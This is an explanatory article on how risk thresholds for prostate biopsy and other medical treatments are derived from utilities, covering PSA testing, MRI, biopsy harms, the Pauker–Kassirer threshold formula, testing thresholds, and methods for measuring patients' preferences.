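# Risk thresholds for treatment and biopsy: how they are derived from patients' and clinicians' values, and how they are used

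## Why a risk estimate needs a threshold

A risk model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of disease from characteristics such as age and test results. Anyone who uses one also needs a threshold probability, which is the lowest risk of disease at which they would choose to act, for example by taking a drug or having a biopsy (the removal of small tissue samples for examination under a microscope). The estimate alone doesn't determine how probable disease must be for treatment or biopsy to be worth its harms. That depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are to the person deciding, and people differ. Biopsy for suspected prostate cancer is a useful example because the procedure is unpleasant and occasionally dangerous, but forgoing it can leave undetected a cancer that is sometimes fatal.

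### A man with an 8% risk

Suppose a man of 66, with no symptoms and no family history of prostate cancer, has a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The prostate makes this protein, and some of it gets into the blood. His result is 6 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL), which most doctors would call raised. Cancer can raise the level, but so can a urinary infection or a recent catheter, and it tends to rise with age even in men without cancer. Where "raised" begins is partly convention. The American Urological Association's guideline, *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Wei, Barocas and colleagues, 2023), traces the cut-off of 4 ng/mL to early studies of the highest levels usually seen in men who seemed free of cancer. The cut-off of 3 comes from a European trial in which men were sent for biopsy at that level and screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer.

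They also report that 25% to 40% of newly raised results return to normal on a second test, so the sensible first step is to repeat the test. The European Association of Urology (EAU) now recommends a repeat test for results between 3 and 10 ng/mL, according to the EAU's *Evolving landscape* (2026), a report from its annual congress.

Say the second result is also 6. For a long time, he would usually have gone straight to biopsy. In many clinics he now has a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan first, which a radiologist scores from 1 to 5; a score of 1 or 2 means that nothing looks suspicious. The European guideline (EAU, 2026) strongly recommends a scan before biopsy in men whose suspected cancer seems confined to the prostate. Wei, Barocas and colleagues (2026), in the amended *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer*, say only that clinicians "may" use one, because the results depend heavily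 on the quality of the images and on who reads them. A German screening trial that they describe gives some reason for this caution, since expert readers found 79% of the significant cancers and local readers using the same cut-off found 55%.

This man's scan is clear. His prostate has a volume of 35 millilitres, so his PSA density (the PSA level divided by the volume of the gland) is about 0.17. The EAU reproduces a table that groups men by scan result and PSA density. Of the 104 men in his group, 8 had high-grade cancer, the aggressive kind that can justify a biopsy, so his estimated risk is 8%. A table like this is a very simple risk model. It also shows why a PSA cut-off cannot replace a threshold probability: among men with a similar PSA density but a scan score of 4 or 5, the proportion with high-grade cancer was 69%.

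Should he have the biopsy? The EAU marks his group "No biopsy" and describes a risk of 5% to 10% as "acceptable". Wei and colleagues advise that doctor and patient may skip the biopsy for now if the risk is "sufficiently low", but they don't give a number. They also discuss a meta-analysis of 72 studies that used a PSA density of 0.15 as the cut-off for omitting biopsy after a clear scan. His PSA density is above that.

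Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That amounts to a threshold of 10%, so at a predicted risk of 8% this doctor would wait. A patient who would accept 20 biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 5% and should have the biopsy. Both accept the 8% estimate but compare it with different thresholds, and without a threshold the estimate is useless for the decision. Vickers and colleagues point out that even a predicted risk of 40% would not help a doctor who had no idea whether 40% was high or low.

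### What a biopsy involves

A urologist or specialist nurse takes the samples with an ultrasound-guided needle while the man is awake under local anaesthetic. The needle goes in either through the wall of the rectum (transrectal) or through the skin behind the scrotum (transperineal). Bryant, Marian and colleagues (2025), in *Local anaesthetic transperineal biopsy versus transrectal prostate biopsy in prostate cancer detection*, randomly assigned 1,126 men at ten UK hospitals to one route or the other. Practitioners took about 12 samples from across the gland, plus three to five from each area that looked suspicious on the scan. The median time was 8 minutes for the transrectal route and 12 for the transperineal.

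Most of the men had some after-effect. In the four months after biopsy, 77% of the transrectal group and 81% of the transperineal group reported at least one complication from a list that included pain and blood in the urine or stool. More serious trouble was less common:

| | Transrectal | Transperineal |
|---|---|---|
| Infection needing hospital admission, within 35 days | 9 of 564 (2%) | 2 of 562 (under 1%) |
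| Unable to pass urine, needing a catheter, within 4 months | 27 of 564 (5%) | 35 of 562 (6%) |
| Any serious adverse event | 25 of 564 (4%) | 14 of 562 (2%) |

The transperineal route hurt more at the time: 7% of men called it "a lot" painful, against 3% for the transrectal. Even so, more than half of each group told Bryant and colleagues that having another biopsy would be no problem, and only 1% to 3% called the prospect a major one. (Nearly a fifth left the question blank.)

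In the trial, the men's median score for erectile function, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell from 18 or 19 before the biopsy to 4 a week later. At four months it was still only 5 in one group and 8 in the other. It is unclear how much of this lasting drop the biopsy caused, because the trial had no group of men who went without one. By four months, more than half of the participants also knew that they had a significant cancer, and some may have started treatment.

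### What a biopsy finds

Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grade groups. Death from a grade group 1 cancer is extremely rare, so Wei and colleagues count a cancer as clinically significant only if it is in grade group 2 or higher. They acknowledge that this cutoff is rough, because many cancers that meet it will never affect how long or how well a man lives.

But a biopsy also finds low-grade cancers. In one multicentre study cited by Wei and colleagues, 44% of the cancers found at a first biopsy were grade group 1. A man with that result becomes a cancer patient and is usually advised to have active surveillance, which means regular checks in place of treatment. Some men get treatment anyway, and a Michigan registry recorded overtreatment even among men with low-risk cancer and less than ten years to live. Vickers and colleagues treat low-grade cancer as overdiagnosis, the discovery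 of a disease that would never have caused trouble. Finding a low-grade cancer therefore counts as a harm of biopsy, or at best as no benefit.

Much of the case for MRI rests on results like those of the PRECISION trial, which assigned 500 men to either a standard biopsy or an MRI scan followed by a biopsy aimed only at any suspicious areas. Doctors found significant cancer in 38% of the men assigned to MRI and 26% of those assigned to standard biopsy. They found insignificant cancer in 9% of the MRI group and 22% of the standard biopsy group.

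Waiting risks leaving a high-grade cancer unfound for a while. The EAU thinks this is unlikely to cause lasting harm as long as men at low risk keep coming back for tests. In a German study that Wei and colleagues describe, 286 men had a clear scan, and most of them put off biopsy and had regular checks instead. After three years, nobody in the study had developed metastatic disease. This is somewhat reassuring, but three years is a short time for a cancer that usually grows slowly.

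### The four outcomes and their value

The man can have the biopsy or not, and he either has high-grade cancer or doesn't. That makes four outcomes. The numbers show what would happen to 100 men with his 8% risk if all of them had a biopsy (top row) or none did (bottom row).

| | High-grade cancer present | High-grade cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | True positive: he learns of a cancer early enough to treat it (8 men) | False positive: he goes through a biopsy and learns that he has no cancer, or only a low-grade one (92 men) |
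| No biopsy | False negative: the cancer stays hidden, at least until a later test (8 men) | True negative: he avoids a biopsy he did not need (92 men) |

"Positive" here means that he goes ahead with the biopsy, whatever it finds. The table also leaves out the possibility that a biopsy misses a cancer. Biopsies evidently missed some in the UK trial, where Bryant and colleagues found significant cancer in 60% of the transperineal group and 54% of the transrectal group, although random assignment should have made the two groups alike.

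A utility is a number for how good one of these outcomes is to a particular person. Researchers often set death at 0 and full health at 1 and score other outcomes relative to those. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For this man, the expected utility of biopsy is 8% of the utility of a true positive plus 92% of the utility of a false positive. The expected utility of waiting uses the same percentages with the two outcomes in the bottom row. The standard rule in decision theory is to pick the choice with the higher expected utility.

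At a 1% risk almost everyone would wait, and at 99% almost everyone would want the biopsy. Vickers and colleagues suggest moving inwards from both ends until the doctor is no longer sure. That point is the threshold probability, and in terms of utilities it is the risk at which the two choices have equal expected utility. (The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for it in 1975.)

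The risk threshold for a biopsy depends on the patient's values and on how safe the procedure is. A man with school-age children who badly wants any lethal cancer found early will have a low threshold for prostate biopsy, and one who hates invasive procedures will have a higher one. Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold above 20% unreasonable for prostate biopsy and one of 2% or 3% hard to justify, though they think a threshold that low could make sense for a skin biopsy, which is much safer.

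### What remains to settle

Taking the 8% at face value is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks agree with how often the disease actually occurs. Of every 100 men with a prediction of 8%, about 8 should have high-grade cancer. A model can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every prediction by ten. The ranking stays the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and does not have a biopsy. Real models have smaller errors, but the EAU warns that every prostate risk calculator is miscalibrated in a population where the cancer is more or less common than it was among the men whose data were used to build the model. This is hard to correct in practice because clinics seldom know their local rate.

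Even a well-calibrated estimate can be imprecise. The 8% in this example comes from 8 cancers among 104 men, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. A man with a threshold of 10% would wait if his risk were 4% but have a biopsy if it were 14%. Under classical decision theory, as Vickers and colleagues describe it, he should choose the option with the highest expected utility however wide the interval is, and researchers should use the interval to decide whether to do more research. Not everyone is comfortable telling a patient that the width of the interval shouldn't affect his choice.

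It is also unclear whose values should set the threshold. Vickers and colleagues write about how doctors value the outcomes for a given patient, often after talking with him. Wei and colleagues want the decision about screening to follow the person's own values and preferences. Doctors' and patients' values can differ. In a German trial of screening at age 45, which Wei and colleagues cite in the 2023 version of their guideline, 35% of the men who met the criteria for a biopsy refused it.

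Another question is where the threshold comes from. The EAU's table uses the label "acceptable risk" but doesn't base it on utilities. Theory can convert utilities into a threshold, and preference studies try to measure those utilities by finding out what people would give up to avoid a bad outcome. Surveys instead ask doctors or patients directly for the threshold. Records of actual practice show who had a biopsy and at what risk, although a man may refuse because of fear or inconvenience rather than a high threshold. Evaluations of risk models take a range of thresholds as given and test whether using the model would lead to better decisions across that range, for example with decision curves, which plot a model's usefulness at each threshold. Some evaluations also examine how much the uncertainty in a model's predictions should matter.

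## Theory: from four utilities to one threshold

The threshold probability follows from the four utilities by a few lines of algebra. Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the utilities of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative, and p for the man's risk of high-grade cancer. His two choices then have these expected utilities:

- Biopsy: p × TP + (1 − p) × FP
- No biopsy: p × FN + (1 − p) × TN

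At the threshold the two are equal. Putting everything that concerns men with high-grade cancer on one side, and everything that concerns men without it on the other, gives:

p × (TP − FN) = (1 − p) × (TN − FP)

The bracket on the left is the benefit, B, which is how much better off a man with high-grade cancer is if he has the biopsy. The bracket on the right is the harm, H, which is how much worse off a man without such a cancer is if he has one. So p × B = (1 − p) × H at the threshold, and solving for p gives the threshold probability, pt:

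pt = H ÷ (B + H)

The formula is even shorter when written in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The odds at the threshold are H ÷ B.

Pauker and Kassirer published this result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces the underlying idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 valued tornado forecasts by the profit from correct warnings minus the loss from false ones. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) recounts a version from the philosophy of science, Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that scientists should demand stronger evidence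 that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the assumptions behind the 1975 formula: the patient either has one particular disease or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the person deciding is willing to go by expected utility. Using expected utility requires, among other things, an ability to rank all the possible outcomes. They don't dispute the algebra, but they doubt that patients' preferences are always definite enough for such a ranking. They add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and trouble measuring utilities. They are not surprised that the method is more widely accepted for decisions about populations than for decisions about individual patients.

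### Only the ratio matters

The threshold depends on the four utilities only through the ratio of H to B. A man could double all four numbers, or add 10 to each, without changing his threshold. How bad he thinks it is to have cancer doesn't by itself affect the threshold either. Someone who dreads cancer may put a low value on both of the outcomes in which he has it, but if he lowers them by the same amount, B doesn't change, because B is how much worse he considers an undiscovered cancer than a discovered one.

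Anyone who knows the threshold can therefore do without the utilities. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states that an analysis with four utilities is exactly the same as an analysis with the single threshold they imply. This is convenient for researchers, but they can't work out the utilities from the threshold alone. A man who thinks biopsies are dreadful and missed cancers catastrophic can have the same 10% threshold as a man who is fairly relaxed about both.

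Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, think the formula is little used because doctors must first put a number on every outcome. They start instead from the patient's risk, p, and calculate how many times worse under-treating must be than over-treating for treatment to make sense. The answer is (1 − p) ÷ p, which is 4 at a risk of 20%. In one of their cases, a healthy 35-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics are worth giving only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and a doctor can judge that without quantifying anything else.

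The man with an 8% risk should have the biopsy if he thinks missing a high-grade cancer is more than 11.5 times as bad as having a biopsy he didn't need. This is the same condition as Pauker and Kassirer's. Their formula needs only a ratio, so the complaint about having to specify four numbers is overstated. Still, how the two harms compare is probably an easier question to put to a patient than "what is your threshold?"

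### A worked example for biopsy

Vickers (2021), in *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis*, puts numbers on the four outcomes of a prostate biopsy:

| Outcome | Utility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No high-grade cancer, no biopsy | 1 | The best possible outcome |
| No high-grade cancer, biopsy | 0.95 | Discomfort and a risk of infection |
| High-grade cancer found | 0.80 | Lasting side effects of surgery or radiotherapy, and the chance that the cancer returns |
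| High-grade cancer missed | 0.35 | A greater risk of toxic treatment, spread and death |

The harm of an unnecessary biopsy is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the benefit of finding a cancer is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The threshold is therefore 0.05 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The doctor in the previous section who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has the same threshold, because 9 of those 10 men would have had an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers's post prints the odds formula with the benefit on top, which would give odds of 9 to 1 and a threshold of 90%, but the 10% it goes on to give is correct. A reader, Giuliano Cruz, queried the formula in a comment.

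Here is what the same utilities imply at several levels of risk, including the two ends of the confidence interval around the man's 8%:

| Risk of high-grade cancer | Expected utility of biopsy | Expected utility of no biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 10% | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 14% | 0.929 | 0.909 |

At 8% he does better to wait, but only by 0.010, a fifth of the harm of one unnecessary biopsy. Close to the threshold the wrong choice costs very little on average. It costs more further away. Vickers also applies the utilities to a whole group of men who were candidates for biopsy, and gets an expected utility of 0.916 if all of them have one and 0.853 if none do. (Those two figures imply that about 23% of the group had high-grade cancer.)

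### How far the threshold moves

Vickers assigned these utilities himself to illustrate the method, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

| Change to the utilities | H | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Unnecessary biopsy 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 6.25% |
| Unnecessary biopsy 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 18.2% |
| Missed cancer 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Unnecessary biopsy 0.90 and missed cancer 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33.3% |

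Raising the value of an unnecessary biopsy from 0.95 to 0.97 brings the threshold below 8% and so reverses the advice to the man with the clear scan. Any value above about 0.961 would do the same. The threshold is this sensitive because H is only 0.05, so a change of 0.02 is a large fraction of it. The same change in the value of a missed cancer would hardly move the threshold.

The 0.95 is also hard to interpret because Vickers sets the best outcome at 1 but doesn't say what 0 stands for. If 0 meant death, as it often does in this kind of work, a man who valued an unnecessary biopsy at 0.95 would accept a 5% chance of dying to avoid one, which hardly anyone would do. If the harm on that scale is really 0.005 and the benefit is still 0.45, the threshold falls to 1.1%, lower than the 2% or 3% that Vickers and colleagues already find hard to justify for prostate biopsy. The threshold stays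 at 10% only if the benefit of finding a cancer is also much smaller. The formula doesn't depend on which scale is used, but all four utilities must be on the same one, and studies of patients' preferences have to ensure that they are.

The threshold depends on medical facts as well as preferences. The European urologists are relaxed about delay for men who keep having tests, which amounts to giving a missed cancer a high value. If that value is 0.60, the threshold doubles to 20%. The cancers that a good scan misses may also be smaller or slower than those it shows. If so, a man with a clear scan has less to gain from a biopsy, and his threshold should be higher than that of a man with the same overall risk and a suspicious scan.

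The harm is an average too. Vickers counts low-grade cancer together with benign findings, and he notes that a fuller analysis, with separate entries for low-grade disease and for minor and major complications, would have 12 outcomes instead of four. The formula still works if H is the average harm across all the outcomes for men without high-grade cancer. Suppose that a biopsy lowers such a man's utility by 0.03 if it finds nothing and by 0.11 if it leads to a diagnosis of low-grade cancer. If a quarter of these men get the low-grade diagnosis, the average is 0.05, as in Vickers's example. If doctors sample only suspicious areas and the proportion falls to a tenth, the average falls to 0.038. The threshold then drops to 7.8%, so a better biopsy technique can justify more biopsies even if nobody's values change.

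### When there is another test to do first

So far the only choices have been to act or not to act, but doctors can often test first and base the decision on the result. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that this third option replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the *testing threshold*, treat without testing above the *test-treatment threshold*, and test only between the two.

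A test has value only if it could change the decision. At a very low risk, most positive results are false alarms, so the disease may be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result. At a very high risk, the disease may still be likely enough to treat after a negative result. Tests can also hurt patients or cost money, which further narrows the range of risks in which testing is worthwhile.

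Two properties of the test enter the calculation. Its sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. Let T be the harm and cost of the test itself, in the same units as B and H. Compared with doing nothing, testing a patient at risk p brings a gain of p × sensitivity × B from the true positives. Against this stand a loss of (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H from the false positives, and T. Setting the total to zero gives the testing threshold:

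[(1 − specificity) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

Comparing the test with treating everyone gives the test-treatment threshold in the same way:

[specificity × H − T] ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) derives both thresholds by writing out the expected cost of each strategy and finding the probabilities at which two strategies have equal expected costs.

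A textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), *Dichotomous tests* (2018), has an example in which an antiviral drug shortens flu by about a day. A patient with flu values this at $160 and the drug costs $60, so the net benefit B is $100 and the harm H of treating someone without flu is $60. The threshold for treatment is 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5%. The example also includes a rapid test with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%.

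| Test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test, free | 4% | 70% |
| Perfect test costing $10 | 10% | 83% |
| Rapid test costing $10 | 17% | 57% |

A $10 charge more than quadruples the risk of flu at which the rapid test becomes worth doing. To find out quickly what limits a test, the UCSF chapter suggests considering whether it would be worth doing if it were perfect, and then if it were free and harmless. Doctors don't do lumbar punctures on feverish infants who look well, for instance, largely because a positive result is too unlikely to justify the pain and risk.

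The formulas can also reveal a guideline's unstated values. In 2013, the European Society of Cardiology advised against non-invasive tests for coronary artery disease in patients with a risk below 15% or above 85%. It reasoned that the tests are right about 85% of the time, so outside this range a doctor would make fewer mistakes by not testing. Böttcher and Felder point out that this treats missing the disease and treating it needlessly as equally bad. It is the same as choosing a treatment threshold of 50%, and it ignores the harm of the tests. If missing the disease were 9 times as bad as treating it needlessly, the range for a free and harmless test would run from about 2% to 39%. A patient with a 10% risk would then have the test, and one with a 50% risk would go straight to treatment.

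Prostate biopsy is the test when a man is considering surgery, and the action when he is considering whether to have the biopsy itself. In the second case, the test is a scan or a blood marker that might make the biopsy unnecessary. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* takes biopsy as the test and removal of the prostate as the treatment. Maximizing expected utility then means a biopsy for practically everyone below a 21% risk of cancer and immediate surgery for everyone above it. Few urologists would operate on a 21% chance of cancer without a biopsy. It seems much more likely that the inputs leave out something that matters to urologists and their patients than that the urologists' judgment is badly off.

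With biopsy as the action, the scheme gives more sensible answers. One candidate for the test is human kallikrein 2 (hK2), a protein in the blood that is related to PSA. Böttcher and Felder use a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 78% for it, and they put the burden of the blood test at 1% of the benefit of acting on a true positive. Combined with Vickers's utilities, these figures give a testing threshold of 6.4% and a test-treatment threshold of 13.3%. The man with an 8% risk falls between them. He should have the biopsy if the result is positive, which would raise his risk to about 17%, and wait if it is negative, which would lower his risk to about 5%. However, the expected gain from the test is only 0.004, and it depends on hK2 being as accurate in men with clear scans as in the men who supplied the data, all of whom had a raised PSA.

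Böttcher and Felder's own prostate example uses an ultrasound examination, hK2 and the ratio of free to total PSA. With a biopsy threshold of 20%, they find that testing makes sense for risks from roughly 10% to 50%. They compare this range with the chance that a German man will develop prostate cancer in the next ten years, which is 0.4% at age 45 and 6.2% at 65. They conclude that men in general shouldn't have these tests unless the benefit of acting is more than 10 times the harm. This conclusion is less certain than the formulas, because the tests may be less accurate in men at lower risk, as they acknowledge, and because the formulas require the chance of having cancer now rather than the chance of a diagnosis over the next ten years.

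### Starting from the effect of treatment

Drug trials usually report how many patients had a heart attack, a clot or a bleed, and seldom report utilities. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, including Pauker, rewrote the threshold in terms of these outcomes in *When should an effective treatment be used?* (2001).

Their starting point is the number needed to treat (NNT), which is how many patients a doctor must treat to prevent one of the events the treatment is for. Treating more patients per event prevented means more side effects per event prevented, and at some point the harm equals the benefit. That point is the threshold NNT. To find it, multiply the rate of each side effect that the treatment causes by how bad the side effect is relative to the event, add up the results, and divide 1 by the total. The lowest event rate that justifies treatment is then:

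minimum event rate = 1 ÷ (threshold NNT × relative risk reduction)

The relative risk reduction is the proportion of events that the treatment prevents. Sinclair and colleagues also derive a longer version that includes money, but it requires someone to put a price on the event and every side effect.

Results from a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues use in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), show how this works. The patients had already had a blood clot in a vein or lung and had finished 6 or 12 months of treatment. Over the next 6 to 12 months, 42 of 594 patients on placebo had another clot (7.1%), compared with 8 of 602 on rivaroxaban (1.3%), a relative risk reduction of about 81%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the extra risk of major bleeding at 4.8%.

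If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold NNT is 1 ÷ 0.048, or about 21. The actual NNT in the trial was about 17, so treatment was worthwhile, though not by much. The minimum event rate is 1 ÷ (20.8 × 0.812), or 5.9%. Patients whose risk of another clot is higher should take the drug. In 1,000 patients at this risk, the drug would prevent 48 clots and cause 48 bleeds.

Here too, the threshold depends on patients' values. According to research that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the minimum event rate to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the rate is 0.3%. Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that the range from 0.3% to 5.9% fits practice guidelines fairly well, since these class a 3% risk of another clot as low and 15% as intermediate. The comparison is loose, because the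 guideline figures cover five years and the trial lasted no more than one. The range also leaves out patients who would accept no extra bleeding to prevent a clot. For them, no risk of clotting, however high, would justify the drug.

This version is a special case of the 1975 formula. When a treatment does the same harm, H, to everyone who gets it, ill or not, the net benefit B is the gross benefit minus H. B + H is then the gross benefit, so the threshold is the harm divided by the gross benefit. In the flu example, that is $60 ÷ $160. In the clot example, the harm is the rate of bleeding times its relative badness, and the gross benefit is the proportion of clots that the drug prevents. The difference is that the threshold is now compared with the risk of a future event instead of the risk of having a disease today.

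### Counting the same outcome twice

Confusing those two probabilities can produce nonsense, as Djulbegovic and colleagues show by putting the rivaroxaban figures into the classic formula. They measure the benefit by the clots the drug prevented in the trial, which is 0.812 × 0.071, or about 5.8%. Dividing the 4.8% risk of bleeding by this gives a threshold of 83%. It would be absurd to require an 83% probability of another clot before giving the drug, and no guideline sets a threshold near that.

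The mistake is to count the chance of another clot twice. The 7.1% already accounts for the fact that most patients won't have one. If the "disease" is also another clot, its probability enters once as the risk of disease and again in the value of treating it. This violates the classic formula's assumption that the value of each outcome doesn't depend on the probability of disease.

Djulbegovic and colleagues address this by defining the disease as the tendency to form clots. Everyone in the trial had already had a clot and therefore had this tendency, so its probability is 1. The uncertain quantity is then the risk of another clot, and its threshold is still 5.9%.

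The 83% is a threshold for the probability that a patient has the tendency, not for the risk of a clot. Suppose patients with the tendency have a 7.1% risk of a clot and patients without it have none. A patient who may have the tendency should then take the drug if the probability of having it is above 83%, which is equivalent to a clot risk above 5.9% (83% of 7.1%). Everyone in the trial had the tendency, so the probability was 100% and treatment was right by this threshold too. The two thresholds conflict only if someone compares the 7.1% risk with the 83% threshold and withholds a drug that would do more good than harm.

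Djulbegovic and colleagues also apply the classic formula using deaths instead of clots. The trial had one death from a clot and none from bleeding, so the threshold is 0%, and the drug would be justified for anyone with any chance of the disease. They accept this as correct in theory but not as a description of what patients would do. Because the threshold rests on a single death, it is of little use as either theory or description.

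For prostate biopsy, the objection changes little. Pathologists define high-grade cancer by how the cells look now, not by whether the man later dies of it. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that the classic formula is appropriate for a cancer diagnosed in this way when the utilities are based on illness or death. The 8% is the man's chance of having such a cancer, and the 0.35 is the value of having it and missing it, averaged over everything that might follow. The value stays separate from the probability as long as he imagines that he really has the cancer when he values that outcome. If he gives a missed cancer a high value because he thinks he probably doesn't have one, he counts the 92% chance of not having it twice, and his threshold is too high. The threshold for a model that predicted *death* from prostate cancer within 15 years would have to come from the treatment-effect formula.

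### Treatments that may fail

Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, argue that Pauker and Kassirer's threshold reflects uncertainty about the diagnosis but not about whether the treatment will work. Including the chance that treatment fails raises the threshold, substantially in some applications. They suggest this might explain why studies of doctors find much higher thresholds than the classic formula gives.

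Suppose that treatment succeeds with probability s, and that when it fails the patient gets all of the harm and none of the benefit. The new threshold is the old one divided by s. If the old threshold is 10%, the new one is 12.5% when treatment works 80% of the time and 20% when it works half the time. In this example, treatment is worthwhile only if the risk of disease multiplied by the chance of success exceeds 10%. A patient at 20% risk should accept treatment only if it works more than half the time, and one at 8% should refuse it even if it always works.

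Djulbegovic and colleagues reply that under expected utility theory it makes no difference whether the effect of treatment enters through the probabilities or the utilities, although they say it does matter in theories that allow for regret. They seem right about expected utility. If B is the average benefit for people with the disease, including those whom treatment fails, the 1975 formula already gives the higher threshold. The threshold is too low only if someone calculates B as though treatment always succeeded.

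That is a danger with biopsy, because the needle may miss the cancer and the treatment may not cure it. Vickers sets the value of finding a cancer at 0.80 partly because the disease may come back, so dividing by a cure rate would count treatment failures twice. But he assumes in his four outcomes that a biopsy always finds a high-grade cancer if there is one. In the UK trial, transrectal biopsy found about nine tenths as many significant cancers as transperineal biopsy. If transperineal biopsy missed none, the threshold for transrectal biopsy would rise from 10% to about 11%.

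## Preference studies: measuring the utilities

Vickers chose the four utilities in his biopsy example himself. To measure utilities, researchers describe a state of health to people and find out what they would give up to avoid it. The answer depends a good deal on whether they must give up safety, years of life or some other aspect of health.

### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the interviewer describes a state, such as leaking urine every day for the rest of one's life. She then offers an imaginary treatment that either restores full health or kills the patient at once, and varies the odds. A man might accept a treatment that works 99 times in 100, refuse one that works 80 times in 100, and be unable to decide when it works 93 times in 100. With full health at 1 and death at 0, that last gamble is worth 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 0 = 0.93. Since he finds incontinence exactly as good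 as this gamble, his utility for incontinence is also 0.93.

Many economists prefer the standard gamble because it uses the same expected utility theory as the threshold formula. It works only if people treat a 7% risk of death as 7%. Many people give risks, especially small ones, more weight than that. They turn down gambles they would otherwise accept given how much they dislike incontinence, so their measured utilities for incontinence are too high.

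Jeong, Cowan and colleagues (2019) illustrate the size of the error in *Robust Health Utility Assessment Among Long-term Survivors of Prostate Cancer*. They used the standard gamble to ask 1,740 men in a prostate cancer registry, typically nine years after diagnosis, about their own current condition. The mean utility for prostate health was 0.934. Correcting the same answers for the way people misjudge probabilities lowered it to 0.866, and another kind of correction lowered it to 0.845. The estimated loss of utility therefore at least doubled, from 0.066 to 0.134 or 0.155, depending on the correction.

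A gamble with death also works poorly for valuing a biopsy, because hardly anyone would risk dying to avoid one. Interviewers can replace death with a milder outcome and then convert the result to time in full health. Suppose a man would accept a 2% risk of permanent incontinence to avoid a biopsy. If incontinence would lower his utility by 0.07 for 15 years, it is equivalent to losing 1.05 years of full health. The biopsy is then equivalent to losing 2% of that, or about eight days.

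### The time trade-off

Sommers, Beard and colleagues (2008), in *Predictors of Patient Preferences and Treatment Choices for Localized Prostate Cancer*, asked men to imagine having ten years to live in excellent health except for one condition, and to say how many of those years they would give up to be rid of it. The question involves no probabilities. The utility is the number of years kept divided by ten, so a man who would give up a year and a half to be rid of incontinence gives it a utility of 0.85.

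This calculation assumes that every year of life is worth the same to him. Most people value distant years less, and those are the years they offer to give up. If a man values years nine and ten half as much as the others, his ten years are worth nine ordinary ones, and giving up the last two sacrifices one ninth of their value. His true utility is 0.89, but the formula gives 0.80. The time trade-off therefore underestimates utility when people value later years less, unlike the standard gamble, which overestimates it when they fear the gamble.

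Some people also reject the exercise. In the survey by Sommers and colleagues, 19 men left the trade-off questions incomplete and five gave unsuitable answers, such as offering to give up more than the ten years they had. At least a tenth of the men in the final sample would not give up any time to be free of metastatic cancer, even after reading a description that included severe bone pain and fractures. They were probably unwilling on principle to trade away life, or didn't take the question as the researchers meant it, since it is hard to believe that they thought metastatic cancer no worse than full health.

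### Rating scales

Rating scales are much quicker. The respondent marks each state on a line from 0, the worst imaginable health, to 100, the best. If a man puts incontinence at 70 and death at 10, the utility of incontinence on the usual scale is (70 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 0.67.

The method assumes that the step from 60 to 70 means as much to the patient as the step from 90 to 100. But he gives up nothing when he marks the line, and he may well put incontinence at 70 without being willing to risk death or lose even a year of life to escape it. People also tend to spread their marks along the line, so the score for a state depends on what else they rate. They give incontinence a lower score when they rate it alongside a cold than alongside bone metastases. Using such scores for a biopsy would probably exaggerate its harm and so raise the threshold.

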